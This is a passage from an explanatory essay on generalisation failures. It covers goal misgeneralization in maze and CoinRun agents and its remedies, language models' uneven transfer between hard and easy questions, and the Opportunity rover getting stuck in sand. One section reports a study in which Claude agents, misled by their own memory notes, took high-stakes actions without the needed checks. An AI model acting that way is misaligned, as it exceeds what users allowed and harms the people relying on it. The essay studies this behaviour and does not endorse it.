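Even so, some behaviour is easier to predict in terms of goals. Brown and Young trained 108 agents in mazes that held only one object at a time, then tested them on all 276 pairs of 24 objects. For each agent, they gave every object a single score, fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs, and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the rest. The predictions were right 89.7% of the time. Unrelated reactions would not have to be that consistent. The results also partly support the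 critics, since individual features drove the preferences, shape usually more than colour.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of Langosco and colleagues' cheese-seeking agents, which had trained with the cheese somewhere in a 5 by 5 region in the upper right of the maze. In a layer partway through the network, they found that 11 of the 128 channels tracked the cheese's position. Raising just one of the 32,768 values in that layer was often enough to send the mouse towards a different part of the maze, navigating around walls on the way. The intervention did not work for every location, and moving the cheese itself was more effective, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

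That agent did not have a single wrong goal, however. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it went to the cheese 71% of the time. It chose the cheese more often when the cheese was close, and three measurements of distance predicted its choice with 82% accuracy. A reasonable summary is that the agent goes for nearby cheese and otherwise heads for the corner.

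In CoinRun, different parts of the same agent learned different substitutes for the intended goal. The agent's critic, which forecasts reward during training, gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the part that chooses actions kept moving the agent right, through the wall, in all 114 cases. Someone who inspected only the critic would have concluded that the agent was aiming for the wall.

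The evidence favours keeping the word "goal" but using it carefully. An agent that relies on a spurious feature can still take many coordinated steps to reach it. A classifier cannot, so the agent's failure is more dangerous. But the first description of the goal that a person thinks of may well be wrong, so it needs tests like the green line and the permeable wall.

### Remedies

More varied training is the simplest remedy, but the amount of variety needed differs a lot between tasks. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels made a large difference. In Shah and colleagues' version, agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins placed anywhere. The maze agents needed variation over a much larger region. Developers therefore have to know which feature to vary, and then test whether they varied it enough.

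Training for minimax regret is meant to find the important levels automatically, by favouring those where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that this works in principle. An agent that sees the whole level could play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. An agent within ε of that minimum scores at most ε below the best possible in any level, and therefore at most ε below it on average in any mixture of levels, however rare those levels were in the original training distribution.

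The experiments used three games: one where the cheese is usually in a corner, one where it is usually on a dish, and a version of Keys and Chests. Agents trained on ordinary random levels needed about 1% of levels to separate the right goal from the wrong one in the dish game, and about 10% in the other two. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. The strongest combination edited difficult levels to make more like them and calculated regret from the exact best score. It performed well in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

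Developers rarely know the exact best score, so they often substitute the best score the agent has achieved on that level so far. With this estimate, the same level-editing method did worse in Keys and Chests than ordinary random training. The estimate is least reliable when chests are scarce, because the agent seldom reaches a high score by luck. It then understates how much the agent is missing, and the method skips the levels the agent most needs. The proof also assumes that the developer can train on levels where the goals lead to different behavior, and that the reward is correct there.

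Armstrong and colleagues tried to recover the intended goal without any rewards from the new levels. Their software compared images from 50 levels with moved coins against rewarded and unrewarded images from training. It produced two hypotheses about what earned the reward, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to reaching the coin. A "prudent" agent pursued the average of the two. Another agent showed a person one image for each hypothesis, then trained on the hypothesis whose image the person chose.

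| Agent | Levels in which it reached the coin |
|---|---|
| Program that only moves right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| Average of both hypotheses | 65.4% |
| Hypothesis chosen by a person | 71.7% |

A single human choice therefore helped considerably, although the best agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The paper presents the problem as solved, which is too strong a claim for a result on one game. The method is also proprietary, and its owner, Aligned AI, took part in the tests.

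A language model can take over some of the person's role. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, paused a cheese-seeking agent's training two thirds of the way through and gave GPT-4 examples of its behaviour. In 80% of queries, GPT-4's response included the possibility that the agent was confusing the cheese with its location. They then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places, used GPT-4 to compare pairs of its paths, and trained a reward model on those preferences. The agent finished its training in the original mazes with this new reward.

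They repeated this for ten sizes of the region where the cheese could appear in training. The agent did better than an ordinary one for seven of the sizes and about the same for the other three. It did no better when the cheese was always in the same place, because going to the corner and going to the cheese were then the same behaviour, and any reward for one would equally reward the other. GPT-4 could solve only 10% of the mazes, but it was right 77% of the time when judging whether a path reached the cheese. Guessing would have scored 50%, because half of the paths did reach it.

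### Language models

Shah and colleagues found a small example in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten worked dialogues in which it asked for the values of two unknown variables and then calculated the result. It handled new expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. Its instructions were to answer once it knew all the values, but in every dialogue it had asked a question first. The dialogues were therefore consistent with both "ask for what you need" and "always ask something", which led to different behavior only when there were no unknowns.

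Demonstrations in current language-model agents are less direct, because they often involve written memory instead of further training. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that keep notes between sessions. In the first session, a user asked the agent to do a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, and told it to stop asking for confirmation. In a later session, the agent had its own note from the chore and faced a simulated high-stakes task, such as changing a payment system, where a check would have revealed a problem.

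Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check less than 1% of the time. With notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so 66% to 81% of the time and Opus 4.7 did so 35% to 58% of the time, depending on the type of task. The notes usually left out the condition that made the request sensible. When the user instead asked the agent to prioritise speed, only 32 of 575 notes tied that request to the current task.

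Liang and colleagues describe the mechanism by comparing two notes. An agent that exactly follows the note "act without asking, during clean-up" causes no harm. If the note reads only "act without asking", the rate of harmful actions rises from zero to the share of later situations in which the agent should have checked first. Similarly, "collect shields" leaves out the condition in "collect shields while there are monsters".

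The comparison is limited because these agents carried an instruction from an easy setting to a more demanding one, the opposite of a move to a sparser environment, and because the notes did not change the models' parameters. A person can also read and correct a note, which is impossible with a trained network's preferences. But correcting the notes might not be enough. When Liang and colleagues gave the two models the full transcript of the first session, with the original context intact, the models still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of cases.

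## Language models trained on hard questions and tested on easy ones

A language model that can solve hard problems may still fail at easier ones. In *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) noted that anyone proficient in calculus can do simple arithmetic, but found that models are less dependable. In this section, a simpler environment is a set of easier questions, and it matters whether they are easier for people or for models.

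### Measuring difficulty from models' answers

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test of transfer between difficulty levels in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They measured difficulty using results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that has scored models on the same tests, rather than human opinion. They collected the answers of between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each of six datasets: ARC (school science), GSM8K (school maths), MATH (competition maths), MMLU-Pro (academic multiple-choice questions), MuSR (questions about long stories such as murder mysteries) and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, a mixture of reasoning tasks that are difficult for language models).

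They then fitted a Rasch model, a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is the language model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It rises to 88% when ability is two units above difficulty and falls to 12% when it is two units below. The fitting procedure estimates the abilities and difficulties that together best explain all the recorded answers.

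Using only a quarter of the models produced nearly the same order of questions, with a rank correlation of at least 0.998 with the original. Two newer models from outside the pool also scored lower on the questions with higher β.

The formula gives each question a single difficulty for all models, so it assumes that any model does better on easier questions. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary models, but it may not hold for a model trained only on hard questions.

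### Training on one level of difficulty

Kordi and colleagues sorted the questions in each dataset by difficulty and divided them into ten equal bins, with about 76 questions per bin in MuSR and about 1,200 in MMLU-Pro. They fine-tuned (trained further) seven existing models on the questions and answers from one bin at a time, using Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters. They then tested each fine-tuned model on the other nine bins and compared its accuracy with that of the same model before fine-tuning.

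Gains were largest in neighbouring bins and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. When the 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest MMLU-Pro questions, it did well on other easy questions, but its results fell quickly in the harder half. On BBH, training on the hardest bins made the model worse at easy questions than before. On ARC, training on any bin made almost no difference to results on the others. On GSM8K, the Qwen models improved moderately across bins, but the Llama models mostly did not.

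The pattern was similar across model sizes and families, so Kordi and colleagues attribute it to the data rather than any particular model. They did not test a mechanism. Part of the shrinkage is probably a ceiling effect, since a model that already gets 95% of the easiest questions right can gain at most five percentage points there. Content probably matters too, because fine-tuning adapts a model to the subjects, formats and kinds of answer in its training bin, and questions of similar difficulty are more likely to share these.

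A ceiling can't explain why BBH scores fell below their starting point. BBH combines many different tasks, and its easiest bin includes one-line logic exercises with the answer "True" or "False". If the hardest bin consists mostly of other tasks, training on it could displace habits that worked on the easy tasks. Questions are in the hardest bin because most models got them wrong, so many of them probably have a tempting wrong answer. Training on them may also teach a model to avoid tempting answers, which would lower its scores on questions where the tempting answer is right.

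In either case, the training includes no easy questions, so it doesn't penalize the model for getting worse at them. Their share α in the formula for a slice of training is zero, so a low training error doesn't guarantee a low error on easy questions.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues observed this kind of forgetting directly in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026). They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits much more common than others, then continued with reinforcement learning on mostly the rare digits. The network's chance of classifying a test image correctly within several attempts rose at first, but later fell as it got steadily worse at the common digits. They report that language models can also forget how to solve easy problems after prolonged training on hard ones. Kordi and colleagues trained their models to copy given answers instead of rewarding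 them for correct ones, so forgetting is a plausible but unproven explanation of the BBH result.

### Human ratings of difficulty

Kordi and colleagues also compared their difficulty scores with measures based on human judgement, such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Most of the rank correlations were between −0.3 and 0.3. The strongest were 0.56 for answer length in MATH and 0.49 for reasoning steps in GSM8K, but the correlation for reasoning steps in MATH was −0.08.

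One ARC question, written for eight-year-olds, asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. The question fell into the hardest bin, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. Both models correctly answered a college-level question about classifying an enzyme, which fell into the easiest bin of MMLU-Pro.

The comparison probably understates the agreement between people and models. Length and school grade are only rough substitutes for how often people get a question wrong, and the MATH questions all came from the highest of that dataset's five official levels, which leaves little variation for a human rating to capture. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) found that average accuracy fell on questions that were harder by human measures, which can happen even when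 the correlation across individual questions is weak.

Actual human answers do not always predict models' results any better, though. Kelly and colleagues had four people try the original version of each question in Humanity's First Exam, the set of easy questions described earlier. The models averaged 89% on questions that all four people got right and 93% on questions that only three got right.

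### Studies that found better transfer

Yang and colleagues built pairs of questions in which the steps needed for the easier one are a strict subset of those needed for the harder one. For example, the easier question asks how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each, and the harder one adds two windows per bedroom and asks for the number of windows. Their consistency score is the probability that a model answers the easier question correctly, given that it has answered the harder one correctly:

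consistency = sum of P(easy correct) × P(hard correct) / sum of P(hard correct)

Both sums run over all the pairs. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest score, averaging 92.2% across maths, programming and instruction following. This means it failed the easier question about 8% of the time when it had solved the harder one. Its average accuracy on all the easier questions was 88.6%, so it was only modestly more likely to solve an easier question when it had solved the harder one.

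Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on different mixtures of easy and hard GSM8K questions, keeping the total at 2,500. Consistency generally rose with the share of hard questions, but a mixture of 80% hard and 20% easy did better than hard questions alone.

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, found larger benefits from hard questions. They used reinforcement learning on a tenth of the available questions and measured difficulty by how often the model failed before training. On GSM8K, Qwen3-14B gained 39 percentage points from the hardest tenth, 35 from a random tenth and 8 from the easiest. Their method has the model answer each question several times and favours the answers that did better than the others. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from that question. Hard questions give mixed results for longer than easy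 ones, which the model soon answers correctly every time.

Training on hard questions helps only if the model sometimes answers them correctly. According to *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters got 29.0% of level 4 MATH questions right after training on only the easier levels 1 to 3, compared with 24.9% after training on all five levels.

Pikus and colleagues tested on whole datasets and did not report easy questions separately, so gains elsewhere could hide a decline on the easiest ones. On one BBH task, which involves following objects through a series of swaps, they found that training on the hardest questions raised accuracy by 14 to 33 points, although the hardest tenth contained only about a dozen questions. Easy and hard questions within one task have the same form, so this result fits the idea that differences between tasks caused much of the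 decline that Kordi and colleagues saw across BBH.

The evidence for transfer from easy to hard questions is also more favourable elsewhere. Hase and colleagues calculated how much of the benefit of training on hard questions a model could get from easy ones:

share recovered = (accuracy after easy training − accuracy without training) / (accuracy after hard training − accuracy without training)

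All three accuracies are for hard questions. The share was usually between 70% and 100%, but it fell when the gap in difficulty was larger. On college science questions, it was 74% with examples from eighth-grade science and 57% with examples from third grade.

Training on easy questions can recover a large share of a very small gain. If training on hard questions raises accuracy from 50% to 51%, an easy set that raises it to 50.8% recovers 80% of that gain. Kordi and colleagues measured the gain itself, so both studies could be right about a dataset like ARC, where fine-tuning barely helps. Hase and colleagues also used very little data, either 8 to 10 examples in a prompt or 160 for training. They believe these examples drew out knowledge the model already had and did not teach it new skills.

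In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score proposed solutions, on MATH levels 1 to 3 and used them on levels 4 and 5. They expected the skill of judging solutions to transfer better than the skill of producing them, because judging can be easier. In programming, using a reward model trained on introductory exercises to choose among 16 attempts at each problem raised a 34-billion-parameter model's success on interview-level problems from 3.3% to 10.7%. Using a reward model to train a smaller maths model raised its accuracy from 44.1% to 53.8% on the easier levels, but only from 14.9% to 16.0% on the harder ones.

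| Study | Measure of difficulty | Training | What the study compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kordi and colleagues | Answers of thousands of models | Fine-tuning on one of ten bins | Accuracy in other bins, before and after |
| Yang and colleagues | Number of reasoning steps | Fine-tuning on mixtures | Success on easier questions, given success on harder ones |
| Pikus and colleagues | The model's own failure rate | Reinforcement learning on a tenth of the questions | Accuracy on a whole test set |
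| Hase and colleagues | Mostly human measures | A few examples or light training | Easy against hard training, tested on hard questions |
| Sun and colleagues | Official levels | Reward models trained on easier levels | Accuracy with and without a reward model |

These differences probably account for much of the conflict. Kordi and colleagues point to their finer bins and their measure of difficulty, since questions that people consider hard may include many that models find easy. The content of the hard questions may matter as much. Calculating the number of windows requires first calculating the number of bedrooms, so training on such questions includes practice at the easier ones. Nothing ensures that the hardest bin of BBH contains the skills needed for the easiest. These differences don't explain everything, because Yang and colleagues saw an improvement with a Llama model on GSM8K,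 where Kordi and colleagues found little transfer in the Llama family. However, the two studies measured different things, and consistency can rise without a general improvement on easy questions.

Training on a single bin also differs greatly from how leading models are trained. They learn from enormous amounts of text, then practise on tasks of many kinds and difficulties. Kordi and colleagues chose single bins to isolate the effect of difficulty, and they note that mixtures remain to be studied. Their results are good evidence that training only on hard questions can be a poor substitute for training on easy ones, but they give little reason to expect a broadly trained model to fail at easy questions.

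### How reliably leading models answer easy questions

Humanity's First Exam tests the leading models on 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. People working without calculators or other tools averaged 91% on the original questions. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, so they at least matched individual people on this measure.

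Kelly and colleagues also measured consistency. They collected six answers to every question and calculated the chance that a model would get all four versions right four times each, 16 correct answers in all. The five best models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A model that was right 97% of the time and made independent errors would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because errors concentrate on particular questions.

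Nobody gave people the same consistency test, so the 86% can't be compared with a human score. The filter described in the first section also makes the questions harder for models than a random sample of easy questions, although 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting the questions. The consistency figure is still useful to anyone who wants to run a model thousands of times without checking each answer.

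Success on one question was surprisingly weak evidence of success on its close variants. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three versions together produced only 11 wrong answers in 324 attempts. The researchers had checked that all four versions followed the same logic and had clear answers. A developer who tested only one of the other three would probably have missed the problem.

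Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all 18 models, although only 58% of the questions included an image. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). These images were present and visible, unlike the blank and missing ones discussed earlier. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also reports consistent weaknesses.

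More reasoning helped much less with images than with text. When Kelly and colleagues switched Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reasoning effort, its consistency fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on maths and symbol manipulation, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision. If a model misreads an image, even long reasoning will usually start from the wrong facts. This weakness probably has little to do with training on hard questions, but it shows that excellent results in advanced mathematics are poor evidence that a model can count the mugs in a picture.

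### Familiar puzzles with trivial answers

Some easy questions are difficult for models because they closely resemble famous hard ones. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) changed a few words or numbers in each of 97 well-known puzzles to make the answer obvious.

In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The chameleons can never all become the same colour, and the proof depends on remainders. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by three. For all the chameleons to match, two counts must reach zero, which is possible only if those counts started a multiple of three apart. In the original puzzle, the counts differ by 2, 2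 and 4, none of which is a multiple of three.

The altered version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple chameleon can now meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all 47 chameleons are maroon. The models Malek and colleagues tested did well on the original puzzles but poorly on the trivial versions, often repeating steps from the harder solution.

The researchers then rewrote 64 of the trivial puzzles in unfamiliar settings. For example, the chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team when they meet a rival. Every model did better on these than on the trivial puzzles in their familiar wording, although the logic was the same. The models therefore had at least some of the ability they needed, but the resemblance to a memorised puzzle hurt their performance. Training covers the hard, famous version of a puzzle much better than a trivial one, because the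 famous version appears all over the internet and a trivial one may hardly appear at all.

Malek and colleagues tested models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now well behind the best, but more recent work found the same weakness. In *The Riddle Riddle* (June 2026), nine models averaged 84.9% on genuine riddles and 50.7% on altered versions that called for a literal answer. The study also measured memorisation by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Models that had memorised a riddle better had 43% higher odds of solving it but 24% lower odds of solving its altered version.

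Language models can now solve most ordinary riddles. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested models including GPT-6.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and at least one of them solved 72 of the 75 riddles in its main comparison. But current models still sometimes answer the familiar version of a question that has been changed. In Humanity's First Exam, 8% of wrong answers, or less than 1% of all answers from the 18 models, came from solving the well-known version of a puzzle or accepting a false premise. Most of the questions were not altered puzzles, so the failure rate on altered puzzles could be much higher.

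## The Opportunity rover on the sandy plains of Meridiani

People can also misjudge a case because it looks familiar. In April 2005, NASA's engineers drove the Opportunity rover onto a low sand ripple on Mars, as they had done with many others. This time it got stuck, and they needed more than five weeks to free it. Opportunity was crossing Meridiani Planum, a plain with countless sand ripples and almost no rocks. In this section, a sparse environment is one with few obstacles and few visual features, like Meridiani.

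The plain was easy by the standards Opportunity's designers had used. According to Maimone, Biesiadecki and colleagues in *Surface Navigation and Mobility Intelligence on the Mars Exploration Rovers*, Opportunity and its twin, Spirit, were required to be able to drive safely on ground as difficult as the rocky site where Viking 1 landed in 1976. The rovers' software checked for hazards with a visible shape, such as rocks, ditches and steep slopes. People had to judge whether the ground was firm enough to hold a rover.

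### Three ways to drive

Engineers usually sent commands once per sol, or Martian day, and could choose among three main ways of driving. In blind driving, the rover followed a path that people had planned from earlier images. It estimated its position mainly by counting wheel turns, and it could stop if it tilted too far or a motor stalled, but it did not photograph the ground ahead. With hazard avoidance, it used pairs of images to map the nearby ground and steered around anything too steep, rough or tall. With visual odometry, it measured how far it had actually moved after each short step but did not look for obstacles.

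Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone (2007), in *Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers*, give the speeds:

| Way of driving | Speed (metres per hour) | Detects obstacles ahead | Detects slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | up to 124 | no | no |
| Hazard avoidance | 10 to 36 | yes | no |
| Visual odometry | up to 10 | no | yes |
| Hazard avoidance and visual odometry | 6 | yes | yes |

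The differences are so large because the rover's processor ran at only 20 MHz and often took two to three minutes to process one pair of images. Energy and temperature limits typically allowed just one and a half to two hours of driving per sol. In that time, the rover could cover 50 metres blind and another 20 with hazard avoidance. The same 70 metres could take up to seven hours with hazard avoidance alone and up to twelve with visual odometry as well. Drivers therefore chose blind driving wherever they judged the ground safe.

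Hazard avoidance might not have helped Opportunity at the ripple that trapped it. The ripple was about a third of a metre high and 2.5 metres wide. If its two sides were equally long, their average slope was about 15 degrees, below the 20 degrees that Biesiadecki and colleagues give as a typical limit for the software. They say the ripple was not a geometric hazard. Visual odometry, the slowest of the three, was the one that could have revealed the problem.

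### Why the plain seemed safe

The drivers had tried visual odometry on the plain a year earlier and found too little for it to track. Biesiadecki, Baumgartner and colleagues (2005) remark in *Mars Exploration Rover Surface Operations* that they "would not actually need" it there because the terrain was so flat. By sol 410, when their account ends, Opportunity had driven more than 150 metres in a sol many times, and it set a record of 220 metres that sol.

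People concluded from these drives that the next ripple would be safe too, though the rover's software learned nothing from them. In *A Mars Rover's Great Escape*, Steve Squyres, the lead scientist for the rovers' instruments, told the journalist Leonard David that blind driving "seemed appropriate in this terrain" because the rover had safely crossed so many other dunes. He added that something was different about this dune.

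The rover team worried about small craters and cracks in the plain, and in April 2004 they added a software check that stopped the rover if its suspension bent unexpectedly, as it would at the edge of a hole. They also reasoned, correctly, that ground with no large visible features has no large steps to hit, but such ground can still be soft.

A record of safe crossings is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a rover has crossed 1,000 ripples without trouble, its drivers can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of such ripples would trap it. At that upper limit, an average of three of the next thousand ripples would still trap the rover, and one could be enough to end the mission. The calculation holds only if the next thousand ripples are like the last thousand.

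The ripples Opportunity had already crossed were probably not representative of those ahead. *Opportunity Mars Rover mission* (Arvidson, Ashley and colleagues, 2011) reports that the ripples in the north, where the rover had come from, were relatively small, and that a region of larger ones began about 280 metres south of where it got stuck. Ripples gave the rover trouble when they were longer than the distance between its front and rear wheels, because all six wheels could then be on a soft slope at once. On a smaller ripple, some of the wheels would usually be on other ground. The earlier crossings were therefore good evidence about small ripples but much weaker evidence about large ones, although both were made of sand and neither looked like an obstacle.

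### Sol 446

On 26 April 2005, Opportunity's 446th sol, the rover began to climb the ripple during a blind drive. Its wheels turned far enough to cover 50 metres, but it moved only about 2 metres. The average slip, which is the share of commanded wheel travel that does not become forward motion, was about 96%. At normal blind speed, that much wheel travel would have taken nearly 25 minutes, and the count of wheel turns would have indicated good progress throughout.

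Slipping in sand tends to get worse. As a wheel sinks, it has more sand to push against, so the motor has to apply more torque to keep it turning at the same speed. The wheel then slips more and digs itself deeper. According to *Looking Back at 'Purgatory Dune'* (2005), a report from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Opportunity's 25 cm wheels dug more than 10 cm into a sand ripple, which the team named Purgatory.

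The team already knew that the rover could not detect slip. In February 2004, on its first attempt to climb the side of the crater where it landed, Opportunity slid in the sand and got only halfway to its target. Mars Daily's *Slip Sliding Away On The Red Planet* (2004) reported that the rover's computer did not register that it had fallen short. However, people expected the rover to slip on that slope.

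### How visual odometry works

Maimone, Cheng and Matthies, in *Two Years of Visual Odometry on the Mars Exploration Rovers*, describe the method, which has six main steps:

1. The rover takes a pair of images with two cameras on its mast. The software selects small, distinctive features, such as the corner of a stone, and spreads its choices across the image.
2. It finds each feature in both images and calculates the feature's position in three dimensions from the difference between the two views. If the two lines of sight miss each other by too much, it discards the feature.
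3. The rover drives a short step, usually no more than 75 cm, and takes another pair of images. At least 60% of the scene has to overlap with the first pair.
4. The software uses the wheel-based estimate of the step to predict where each feature should now appear. It searches around that place and calculates the feature's new position.
5. It picks a few features at random, works out what movement of the rover would explain their new positions, and counts how many other features fit the same movement. After many repetitions, it keeps the features that fit the most successful answer.
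6. It calculates the movement again from these features, giving more weight to those with more precise positions, and corrects the rover's estimated position.

The visual odometry software makes no correction if it tracks too few features, an internal check fails, or its calculation does not converge. The rover then keeps its wheel-based estimate, which cannot detect slip. If the wheels turn far enough for a 60 cm step but slip is 90%, the estimated position moves forward by 6 cm when visual odometry works and by 60 cm when it fails. Bare sand makes tracking more likely to fail and can also make the wheels slip, so the drivers wrote commands that counted failed updates and stopped the rover after too many.

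By early March 2005, visual odometry had succeeded in 590 of 609 attempts on Spirit (97%) and 828 of 875 on Opportunity (95%). These rates are poor evidence of how well the method works on the sandy plain, because drivers had mostly used it on slopes, where there was usually rock to track. Opportunity's average tilt during these attempts was 18 degrees.

The count also includes some wrong answers, since "success" only means the calculation produced a result. On sol 235, the cameras faced two small rocks on otherwise smooth ground, and the largest shape in view was the rover's own shadow. The software found more features along the shadow than on the rocks. Because the shadow moved with the rover, the software estimated the rover's movement incorrectly.

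Testing on Earth had concealed another dependence on visual features. The wide-angle cameras on the rover's body seemed to work well for visual odometry in an indoor test area, but engineers later realised that the software had largely been tracking features on the walls. The test area had the right kind of ground, but its walls, much like the opponent's paddle in Pong, provided useful cues that the target environment lacked. The team therefore used only the mast cameras for visual odometry on Mars.

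### Making features on bare sand

The software could not search for a better view, so people had to choose where to point the cameras. This choice rarely mattered for Spirit because there were so many rocks around it. Opportunity's drivers had to look for the most detailed ground nearby while keeping the rover's shadow and shiny solar panels out of the picture.

On the ripples, there was often nothing suitable to track in any direction. But the rover's wheels left clear marks in the soft sand, with enough detail to track. The drivers therefore pointed the cameras at these marks, and often drove the rover backwards so that its body did not block the view.

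They also used this method to free Opportunity from Purgatory. After weeks of planning and tests, they began on sol 463 to turn the wheels far enough for 2 metres of travel at a time, then measure the rover's movement against its tracks. Slip stayed between 98.9% and 99.5%, and the rover moved at most 7 cm per sol in the first eight sols of measured driving. Comparisons with sharper images from another pair of cameras showed that the measurements had an average error of less than 2 mm per update.

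The commands continued only while visual odometry showed that the rover had barely moved. If it measured substantial movement or could not produce an estimate, the rover had to stop. This time, the rover could not keep driving on its wheel count after a failed update. On sol 484, the software failed three times because the rover had finally moved too far for it to match the images, and the drive ended as planned.

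### Slip models from Earth

Before and during the mission, engineers measured how much a test rover slipped on a tilting platform covered with sand. Maimone and colleagues report that the resulting tables matched Opportunity's slip on pure sand remarkably well during its first two months, when it was inside Eagle Crater. The tables covered driving straight up a slope, straight across it and at 45 degrees, but not other directions, bare rock or mixtures of rock and sand.

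Slip was extremely hard to predict on mixed ground, which Maimone and colleagues say includes low ripples of sand. The ripples at Meridiani had small iron-rich spheres concentrated on their crests and a mixture of sand, spheres and dust inside, though a ripple may look like pure sand. Their surface may have been a poor guide to how they would behave under a wheel. In 2005, Biesiadecki and colleagues called slip prediction "a black art" that combined the Earth tests with the slope, the number of wheels likely to be on rock and the slip on recent drives.

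Spirit's drivers could not always tell from the look of the ground how much the rover would slip. On sol 399, the rover stopped making progress on a 16-degree slope. A few metres further on, it had only 20% slip on a 19-degree slope, though the drivers could see no difference in the surface.

Slip can also rise abruptly as a slope steepens. *Traverse Performance Characterization for the Mars Science Laboratory Rover* reports that in later tests for the Curiosity rover, the vehicle slipped moderately on 10-degree slopes of loose sand but became embedded at 17 degrees. These angles may not apply to Opportunity, which is a different vehicle. But if its slip rose in a similar way, drives on gently sloping sand would have given little warning that it could get stuck on a slightly steeper ripple.

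Engineers have since built better models. In *Simulations of Mars Rover Traverses* (2013), Zhou, Arvidson and colleagues describe a simulator of the rover's moving parts and the forces between each wheel and the soil. They checked it in laboratory and desert tests, then used it to explain why Opportunity slipped so much on a later ripple. In an earlier analysis of a slip on sol 2220, Arvidson and colleagues had adjusted some of the soil's properties until the simulated drive matched the real one. This method helps explain a past incident, but it requires data from the drive, which a driver approaching a new ripple does not yet have.

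### Stopping to check

After the escape, the team stopped relying on prediction alone. At first, Opportunity could drive blind over sand for at most 5 metres before it had to check for slip. To do this, it drove a further 20 cm with visual odometry and compared its actual movement with the movement of its wheels. If slip exceeded a limit the drivers had set, the rest of the drive was cancelled.

If a check takes three minutes, a rover using this method can cover nearly 60 metres in an hour, compared with 10 metres under continuous visual odometry. The checks limit how long the rover can keep digging into soft sand, but they do not prevent it from driving into the sand.

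By April 2005, when Opportunity got stuck, Spirit's drivers were already using slip checks, which they had adopted after a stone jammed one of the rover's wheels on sol 339. About two weeks before Opportunity got stuck, visual odometry had stopped Spirit at more than 90% slip, with rocks about to fall into a wheel. So the team had good evidence that the checks worked. But Spirit was on a steep hillside, where everyone expected trouble, while Opportunity was on a plain that looked safe.

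That October, the new routine stopped the rover before it got stuck. *Opportunity Backs Out Of Potentially Sticky Situation* (2005) reports that on sol 601 the rover drove 34 metres with no more than 2.5% slip. For sol 603, the team planned a 45-metre drive, with the first 35 metres driven blind and slip checked every 5 metres. The first check measured 44.5% slip, above the 40% limit, and the rover stopped with its front wheels 4 to 5 cm deep. On sol 605, it backed out onto rock.

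Maimone (2009), in *Planetary Rover Systems*, compares the two incidents:

| | Sol 446 | Sol 603 |
|---|---|---|
| Blind driving, by wheel turns | 50 m | 5 m |
| Actual progress | 2 m | 4 m |
| Recovery time | 5 weeks | 1 day |

The rover advanced 4 metres out of 5, so slip averaged about 20% over the whole stretch. Slip measured at the end was more than twice that, so the rover was probably already digging in.

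Slip checks did not fully solve the problem. Opportunity got stuck again in May 2006, in a ripple called Jammerbugt, and needed six sols of work to get out. In April 2010, on sol 2220, a check stopped it on another ripple at about 58% slip. By then the rover checked for slip only about every 20 metres, and Arvidson and colleagues call the timing of that check fortuitous.

The more lasting change was to the route. Soon after the escape, Squyres said the team would try to keep the rover in the troughs between ripples. Later, planners used detailed orbital images to find fields of large ripples, which they called "purgatoids", and sent Opportunity on a long detour to the southwest to avoid them.

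## The Ingenuity helicopter over featureless sand

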